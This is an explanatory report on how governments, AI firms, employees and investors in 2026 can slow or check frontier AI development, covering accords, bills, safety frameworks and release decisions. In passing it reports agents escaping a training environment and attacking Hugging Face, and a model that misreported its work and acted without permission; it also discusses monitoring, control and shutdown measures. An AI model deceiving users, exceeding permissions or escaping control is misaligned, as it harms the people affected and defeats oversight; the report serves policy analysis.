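Government contracts gave the US executive a way to put pressure on Anthropic in early 2026 without any new law. The Defense Department had awarded the firm a contract worth up to $200m in July 2025. It then demanded the right to use the firm's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the firm a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage or spying. He also said that military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic.

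Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures after finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the firm's public criticism of the government. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different statute while it considered the case. Neither provisional ruling settled how far a government may go when a supplier refuses its terms.

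A government is entitled to choose what it buys, and if one supplier's restrictions don't suit the army, it can go to another. The designation went further because it threatened Anthropic's dealings with other companies, including some of its cloud providers, which also sell to the military. A firm of Anthropic's size could survive losing a $200m contract, but perhaps not losing its computing power.

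In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) cite the episode as proof that the executive branch can move very quickly, but they consider the present one too "capricious" to rely on in a crisis. A government that can punish a firm for keeping a safety restriction could use the same tool to demand one, and firms would struggle to predict which it would do.

Purchasing rules are less open to abuse if a government publishes them in advance, applies them to every bidder and gives reasons that a court can review. California began working on rules closer to this in March 2026, when *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) announced a plan to explore standards that companies would have to meet on privacy, security and misuse before selling AI to the state. But a firm can avoid such standards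 by giving up the state's business.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Trump administration has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements. On its first day, in January 2025, it revoked President Biden's order placing requirements on AI developers. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order inviting firms to submit their most advanced models for government review before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later got into outside systems during tests in a series of incidents.

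On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use the new term. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, did not sign.

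Under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
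2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other layers, receives their reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks use a similar structure, but a public supervisor can also inspect a bank's books and restrict its business. The accord has no such supervisor, and the auditor reports to a committee of the firm's own board. The accord creates no new legal duties, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. None of the four layers requires a firm to get permission before training or releasing a model, to stay below any level of capability or to slow down.

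Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He also defended self-policing, telling reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to "get into these models" because they are so complex. But the accord's third layer assumes that outsiders can do this. If an auditor can assess a firm's controls, a public inspector with the same access and skills could too.

Several checks on the same controls give less protection if they all rely on the same evidence. If the internal team, the auditor and the board committee each missed one fault in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one fault in 125 would get past all three. But if all three relied on the same test results, any fault the tests missed would get past all of them. The external auditor therefore needs to run its own tests.

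An auditor also needs to be independent of the firm that pays it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the question is a good one, because a firm that can hire and replace its own auditor can look for a lenient one.

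The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has now agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. They have set no date for the auditors to finish.

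The companies agreed these dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it will also consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes its first official meeting, on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, ending in mid-February 2027. The task force ordered a report on AI risks and is planning a system for firms to warn the government of breaches and other incidents, but it did not discuss new laws at the meeting.

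Some of the people involved expect the accord to lead to further measures. Its text says that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and Amodei called it only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks, however, treated it as the solution, with the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The accord has already produced dates that journalists and customers can check, which many corporate pledges do not. But nobody can force a firm to meet those dates, and the firms with the most to hide have the most reason to miss them.

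### Proposals to make safety rules compulsory

Members of Congress have proposed several laws, and they disagree mainly over what would happen to state rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes standards that would be uniform across the country, with duties that depend on a developer's size. Those duties include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports.

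Trahan outlined a revised version of the bill on 19 November. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, it would set a federal floor, normally a minimum that states may exceed. That would be a large change, because a floor could leave SB 53 in force, while a uniform standard could override it. The revised bill also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Three other members of Congress announced the SAFE AI Act the same day.

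In September, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a much more drastic bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). None of these bills had become law by late November, and Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. The White House's own national policy framework (2026) is also only a proposal.

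California may act sooner. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required a "kill switch" for dangerous models. In September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI agents, he ordered officials to reconsider the idea, as Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, explains. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises the resulting report. It recommends that:

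- the state set baseline standards for all AI companies;
- independent bodies test models throughout training, development and deployment;
- companies prepare verified procedures for shutting models down, which the state could order them to use in an emergency;
- the state have the power to cap recursive self-improvement.

An emergency order to switch off an AI model would work best if the model runs only in data centres its developer controls. It would be much weaker against a model that anyone can download, or one that had already copied itself to computers abroad. Officials would also need to recognise the emergency in time, and to know that switching the model off would not disable a hospital or power grid that depends on it.

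A cap on recursive self-improvement would be hard to define because firms already use AI to write code and run experiments. A rule against any use of AI in research would stop ordinary work, while a rule that applied only when humans contributed nothing would come too late. Hashim, Irwin and Ford mention limiting the share of computing power that firms may use for research and development. Officials could measure that more easily, but a firm might relabel research as customer service, and a more efficient algorithm could allow the same progress with less computing power.

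Governor Newsom, who issued the report, used its announcement to attack Trump, but the plan does not depend on him. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on the report's recommendations from January 2027. A California law could affect people far beyond the state, since a firm based there would find it awkward to train one model for Californians and a more dangerous one for everyone else. The firm could move its research elsewhere, but it would lose staff and time.

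### The United Nations and China

*Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) gives a campaigner's account of the week in September 2026 when world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

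None of this obliges an AI firm to do anything. The scientific panel can assess evidence but has no authority over firms or governments. The Security Council can pass binding resolutions, but the United States and China can each veto them. The speeches may still help governments agree on what the danger is, which they would need to do before negotiating a treaty.

Countries without leading AI firms can still set conditions for access to their markets. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, urges every country to license AI development, hold companies liable for harm and keep companies out of its market if they fail basic safety requirements. If the 22 countries adopted the same conditions, a firm would face them as a single large market. Their declaration does not commit them to do so, and a government that wants the latest models for its own economy may be reluctant to impose such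 conditions.

China's position is less settled than its public statements suggest. After Amodei called in September for slower AI development, a foreign ministry spokesman accused American organisations of "fearmongering", and China said it had no plans to slow down. Yet White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* also reports that Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, described AI as a possible threat to the Chinese Communist Party. A government can reject a slowdown that it suspects would protect American firms and still want to prevent accidents that would endanger its own rule.

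A US–China hotline for AI incidents would serve that shared interest and require much less of either side than a treaty. Suppose an American firm's agent breaks into the computers of a Chinese power company during a test. Chinese officials might take it for an attack by the US government and retaliate. Using the hotline, US officials could explain what had happened and help them shut the agent out. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct link in 1963 for similar reasons, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous.

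US officials could use the hotline to warn China only once the American firm had told them about the incident. If the firm took nearly three months, as OpenAI did to inform Australia after the Medicare breach, they would have nothing to tell Beijing when the warning mattered most. China would also have to believe the explanation, and a state that had launched an attack could falsely claim that an AI agent had escaped. Each government would therefore need technical records that the other could check.

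### What officials know, and when they can act

Legislation is slow compared with current forecasts of AI progress. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its obligations for general-purpose models until August 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford describe some people who expect recursive self-improvement as early as the summer of 2027. Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, has said that technological progress has already made the AI proposals of an earlier House task force obsolete.

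Delay is partly a choice, however. In March 2020 Congress passed a $2tn economic rescue package within about a week of the Senate's first draft. A legislature can also prepare for events it cannot predict by giving an agency powers in advance, as the California report recommends. That saves time in an emergency, but it gives the agency wide discretion, and the dispute with Anthropic is a warning that officials may misuse it.

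Governments depend on AI firms for much of what they know about AI. In September 2026 White reported that Anthropic had decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute. Even a legal duty to report covers only what the law defines. SB 53 applies to "critical" safety incidents, so a firm might decide that a breach with minor effects, like the one in Australia, did not qualify. The *New York Times*, which had seen company emails, revealed that OpenAI had disregarded staff warnings about security months before its agents attacked Hugging Face. A regulator with its own inspectors or protected contacts inside the firm might have learned of the warnings before the attack.

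Public spending can reduce dependence on AI firms. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and safety testing. Scientists could use such a cluster to test methods without a firm's permission, although they would still need the firm's cooperation to study its unreleased models. Governments also have to pay enough to hire inspectors who could earn far more building AI systems.

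A government may not want to use its powers. Trump regards American dominance in AI as a source of economic and military strength, and a state that fears falling behind has the same reason to cut corners as a firm does. Officials can also have conflicting duties. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary who is building the task force's system for reporting incidents, belongs to the department that wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models. A firm might hesitate to tell a customer about a fault that could lose it a contract, and a department that urgently wants a model might be slow to act on the report. An agency that neither buys nor promotes AI would be a better place to send such reports.

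## What AI firms can do: control over development and release

AI firms have leverage because they make the first decisions about their models and know more about them than anyone else does. A firm chooses what to train, which behaviour to reward, which dangers to test for, which of its staff may use the finished model and who outside the firm may have it. It has already made most of the important decisions by the time an official reads an incident report. Others can intervene early only if the firm lets them in or a law forces it to.

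On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Everyone who ran that software had depended on Anthropic to test for this ability, recognise it and keep the model from leaking.

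### From a capability threshold to a decision

Leading firms describe how they will make these decisions in documents usually called safety frameworks. A framework names dangerous abilities in advance and ties each one to precautions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* works roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI defines two thresholds, High and Critical, for dangers such as cyberattacks. A model at the Critical level for cyberattacks could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.
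2. Staff test the model and report whether it has reached a threshold.
3. Engineers add safeguards, and a second report gives the evidence that these work. A High model needs them before release. A Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it.
4. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reads both reports, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation.
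5. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

OpenAI went through this process with GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it had already stopped some frontier training for two weeks, and OpenAI says it restarted one large training run only on 28 August. Its safety overview describes new safeguards, including stricter isolation, monitoring of all the model's actions and written reasoning, and an alignment test that could block internal use. In September OpenAI released Astra first to a limited set of organisations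 and then to paying customers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company kept the most powerful hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI acted because it could not show that Astra fell short of the threshold. This rule is more cautious than waiting for proof that a model is dangerous, since tests can reveal an ability but can't prove its absence. For example, a model that misbehaves in 1% of cases would still pass 300 independent tests in a row about one time in 20. If customers then used it a million times a day, it would misbehave 10,000 times a day.

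A framework can't replace managers' judgement. They set the thresholds, choose the tests and decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and they can rewrite the framework itself. In August, with its largest planned training run on hold, OpenAI was already preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

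### Who can stop a release

A few people in each company make the final decision.

| Firm | Who decides | Who else could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | The board; a separate trust elects most of its members |
| OpenAI | The company's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
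| Google DeepMind | Internal safety and compliance councils | Google's executives and board |
| Meta | Senior executives, under the company's 2025 framework | Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most shareholder votes |
| DeepSeek | Management under its founder, Liang Wenfeng | Chinese officials, for a service offered to the public in China |

Of the five developers, only DeepSeek, which is Chinese, needs approval from an outside body before a public launch, because China requires a security assessment. The European Commission can order any of the five to withdraw a model from the EU market, but that power is most useful after release. American officials can review a model before release only if the firm agrees.

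OpenAI's board committee can delay a launch over safety concerns, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* when the company created the committee in its present form. Its members do not run the company day to day, but they still rely on tests designed mostly by the company's staff. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power in April 2026 to request an external review of the firm's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. The trust could also replace directors who allowed a reckless release, but the model would already be in use.

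DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, and Meta did the same with its Llama models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Once they are public, nobody can recall every copy, so the decision to release them is effectively final. A firm therefore needs stronger evidence of safety than it would for a release it could reverse.

### What holding back has cost

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also more deceptive about what it had or had not done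 for a user (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). She said it also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

Neither fault is a dangerous ability of the kind the framework's thresholds describe. OpenAI gave up a finished and more capable product because it could not rely on how the model would behave, which is better evidence of restraint than any statement of principle. But the sacrifice was limited, because GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Customers would also have disliked an agent that misreported its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to shelve the model. A firm would find it harder to shelve a model that its customers loved and only outsiders had reason to fear.

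OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). It has not put a figure on that cost.

According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. It also postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei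 said no particular incident had prompted this. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following, including senior leaders from the teams that build the models.

Those people are expensive and can't improve Anthropic's products in the meantime. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

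The postponement may not slow AI much either. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the firm's other research would continue. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate leaves out the main purpose of the six weeks, which is to make the model harder to steal and better aligned.

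### Pledges that firms have weakened

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as the research institute GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2025 version was more flexible. If Anthropic could not introduce the required safeguards immediately, it could use other measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

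On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced much of the policy. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the firm's recommendations for the whole industry from what it will do itself, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic still commits to delaying development in some circumstances, mainly if it leads the field and judges the risk of catastrophe to be significant. It also publishes a report on its overall risks every three to six months. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that these reports should be candid even when a model is dangerous but adds little to the danger from rivals' models. Outsiders therefore learn more than before, but Anthropic's promise to stop development is weaker.

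OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. It had previously said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk". Under the new framework, it might release one with a "critical risk" if a rival had already released something similar, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that its own release did not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

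When a firm relaxes its safety rules to match a rival, how much risk it adds depends on the danger. Terrorists who want help making a pathogen need only one capable model, so a second may add little risk. But if a model could escape control, every further model adds another chance of disaster. Suppose that four firms each accept a 1% risk of an escape and a fifth accepts 3%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one escape is 6.8%. If the four relax their rules to match the fifth, the chance rises to 14.1%, even though each of them can say that it has only matched a rival.

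### Proposals to slow the whole field

If firms relax their rules because rivals do, a slowdown that covers all of them could remove that reason. In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. On 28 July, 1,134 people who worked at companies building frontier models published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists their employers as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller developers. Amodei also signed. By early August 1,324 people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026).

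*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees who signed an open letter asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and the letter did not bind their employers. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but in equally conditional terms, saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

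Amodei's September essay called for an immediate slowdown because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could pursue targets that nobody had given them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can now study deception and cheating in real agents, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

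The essay proposed three steps. The first was to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and this was the only step Anthropic committed itself to. The second was for AI firms in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. This would need government support, because competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to limit output. The third was for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

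In November Amodei added five principles for legislation. They ask much more of the law than Anthropic has so far done alone.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a firm starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents | Publishes regular risk reports under its own policy |
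| Testing and auditing | Tests by public agencies or licensed outsiders, and a government power to block releases, training and internal use | Admits outside testers but gives none of them a veto |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier firm | Has begun to provide it |
| Speed limit | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones | Will wait 14 days, as an experiment |
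| Pacing | No training or deployment beyond set thresholds without matching gains in safety and security | Has postponed one pretraining run by at least six weeks |

Under the fourth principle, a public agency could make the waiting period much longer. Amodei also wants states to be free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and firms to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they have obeyed every rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. These positions count in Amodei's favour, because a firm that only wanted a light federal law to protect it would have asked for the opposite.

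Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period has drawn more criticism. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds it hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of greatest danger, so the waits would total 84 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because older models could continue the research during each wait. Lifland estimates that a 14-day rule throughout this period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months. These are medians from a very uncertain model, but they suggest that even the stricter rule would fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

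Amodei and Lifland also disagree about how to apply the fifth principle. CyberScoop reports that Amodei is open to limits on the computing power that firms use for AI research, but prefers to block models that lack the necessary safeguards, because this gives firms an incentive to build safer ones. Lifland sees more promise in limits on computing power. Decisions about whether a model is safe enough will be contentious as long as the science of risk assessment is so immature, whereas an inspector can measure how much computing a firm uses. But a limit on computing would slow careful and careless firms equally. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and would therefore require an agreement with China.

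Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* hours after Amodei's November essay appeared. They proposed that AI firms agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a firm would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Where the first limit is set should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

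Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 2, and one that always gave it one tenth would score 10, so a lower score is better.

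Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and firms could compare their scores if they all used the same text and none had trained on it. But it does not measure what an agent can do with tools, and rewarding an agent for completing tasks can make it more capable without making it better at predicting text. The score is also hard to translate into a limit relative to human ability. In 2022, language models could predict the next token better than people but could not do most office jobs.

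Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. But Constantin points out that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that firms respected it or what would happen to a firm that did not, so OpenAI has accepted no specific limit on itself. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This description is too dismissive of the proposal's demand for safeguards at each step, but a firm could still move an evolving limit whenever it got close.

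In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) responds to Altman's warning by pointing out that he runs one of the companies that could slow down. OpenAI answers that careful firms would fall behind without shared rules. That is a reason for a firm not to stop alone for years, but it could still publish a numerical limit that it would observe as long as its main rivals did the same. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be permitted to regulate itself at all, and observes that Amodei called for a slower race while Anthropic was winning it.

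### What employees can refuse

Employees can slow an AI firm down without any new law, because they know its test results and the firm can't quickly replace its best researchers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025.

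Employees can also defeat their own firm's safeguards. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal power to remove him, but it could not run the company without its staff. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a high price, which gave them a financial reason to want the old leadership back.

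In early 2026 nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They signed even though the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing. Signing a letter is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, but managers can learn from the signatures how many people might leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns. Nolan reports that on the day the company's shares began trading, Coxon spoke outside its headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement.

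Employees may lose their leverage as AI does more of their work. Anthropic disclosed in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code. If AI also takes over most of the research, managers will worry much less about a threat to walk out. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* therefore have a reason to ask for binding rules while their employers still need their work.

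### Does good practice spread?

Amodei's own account of Anthropic's recruitment is weak evidence for a "race to the top", but some of what the firms have done is public.

The best recent example in his favour is access for outside evaluators. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) records that when Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them employee-like access, Altman replied publicly that OpenAI "will do the same". But Altman added that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, so the company might have taken a similar step anyway.

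Safety frameworks spread too. OpenAI published its own three months after Anthropic, followed by Google DeepMind in 2024 and Meta in 2025. GovAI notes that such frameworks then became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. One firm's voluntary practice helped to produce rules for others, which is perhaps the strongest evidence for Amodei's general idea. But governments had also been asking for these frameworks, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. Official pressure, rather than competition for recruits, could explain much of the imitation.

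Other cases count against the claim that there is a race to the top. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough and it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic did not postpone its next pretraining run until November. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating for the arrangement it had rejected, so its refusal created an opening for its rivals. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have also weakened their promises to pause since 2023, whereas a race to the top should have strengthened them.

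Another reason Mowshowitz doubts the recruitment evidence is that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise its safety practices to seem a good fit, and may then give the companies they turn down a false reason for choosing it. He also argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into both a race towards better practice and a race towards superintelligence, and that even the best current practice is far from adequate.

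Competition for recruits seems to spread practices that are visible and require little sacrifice, such as publishing a framework or admitting evaluators, but there is much less evidence that it spreads restraint that requires major sacrifices. A better test would be whether rivals adopt demanding precautions that recruits can't see, and whether they do so after losing recruits rather than after an accident or a new law. OpenAI's biggest sacrifices of 2026 followed the attack on Hugging Face, an agent's escape from its training environment and a model's poor results in safety tests, and each can be explained without a shortage of recruits.

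## What investors can do: capital, votes and contracts

AI firms need investors' money because they order computing capacity long before any customer pays to use it. An investor can ask for something in return, such as a seat on the board or a promise about safety. The firm is most likely to agree just before the investor pays. Afterwards, the investor has to rely on a contract, a vote or persuasion.

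### From the first investment to the stock exchange

| Tool | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Giving or refusing capital | In early funding rounds, or when the firm needs more than others will supply | Another investor may pay instead |
| Contract terms | When the investor signs | Somebody has to notice a breach and enforce them |
| Board seat | While the firm is private | The other directors can outvote one member |
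| Votes | After the firm lists its shares, if no founder has a majority | Most shareholder proposals are only requests |
| Private engagement | At any stage, if the investor has another tool in reserve | Outsiders can't tell whether it works |
| Lawsuits | After directors have broken a duty or a promise | They are slow and usually follow the harm |
| Selling | Shortly before the firm issues new shares | The buyer takes over the stake |

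Early investors have the most power to set terms. If a start-up's only offer is $20m from one fund, that fund could insist that an outside evaluator test every model before release. Once the firm is worth hundreds of billions of dollars, many investors compete to buy in, and the firm would probably pass over one that insisted on such testing.

In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a $40bn investment in OpenAI, but reserved the right to put in as little as $20bn if the company had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI restructured in October and dropped its old cap on investors' returns. Investors can therefore change how an AI firm governs itself by attaching conditions to their capital, though SoftBank's condition removed a limit on profit and was not meant to improve safety.

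Investors in private firms often get a board seat as well. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), reports that before Anthropic listed its shares, holders of its preferred stock elected one of its seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. Under earlier versions of the company's charter, certain decisions needed either the approval of 61% of the directors or the consent of the investors' director.

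Shareholder lawsuits have occasionally changed how a listed company is run. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent, settled a shareholders' claim over alleged breaches of competition law by agreeing to spend $500m on compliance over ten years and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. But those shareholders could point to legal trouble that had already happened, and it would be much harder to sue over a catastrophe that might happen. A Delaware court has also refused to let Meta's shareholders claim for damage to their wider portfolios.

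Selling shares does little by itself, because the firm keeps its money and computers. Anthropic sold its shares for $83, and they closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026. The higher price did not change how much Anthropic had raised, because investors were trading with each other (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

A large sale of shares can lower their price and so make new capital more expensive, but the effect is modest. A firm worth $1.5tn that wants to raise $80bn has to issue new shares equal to 5.3% of its existing shares. If a boycott cut the share price by a tenth, the firm would have to issue 5.9%. The price would also recover if less concerned investors thought the shares were a bargain and bought them.

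Refusing to buy new shares or bonds is a stronger step, because the firm itself goes without the money. Even a rich listed company may need investors to build quickly. In June Alphabet (2026) proposed selling $80bn of shares to pay for AI infrastructure. Its operations had brought in $164.7bn in cash in 2025, so it could have kept building without the sale, though more slowly. A refusal would matter more to a younger firm that depends on outside money.

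### How shareholders have voted on AI

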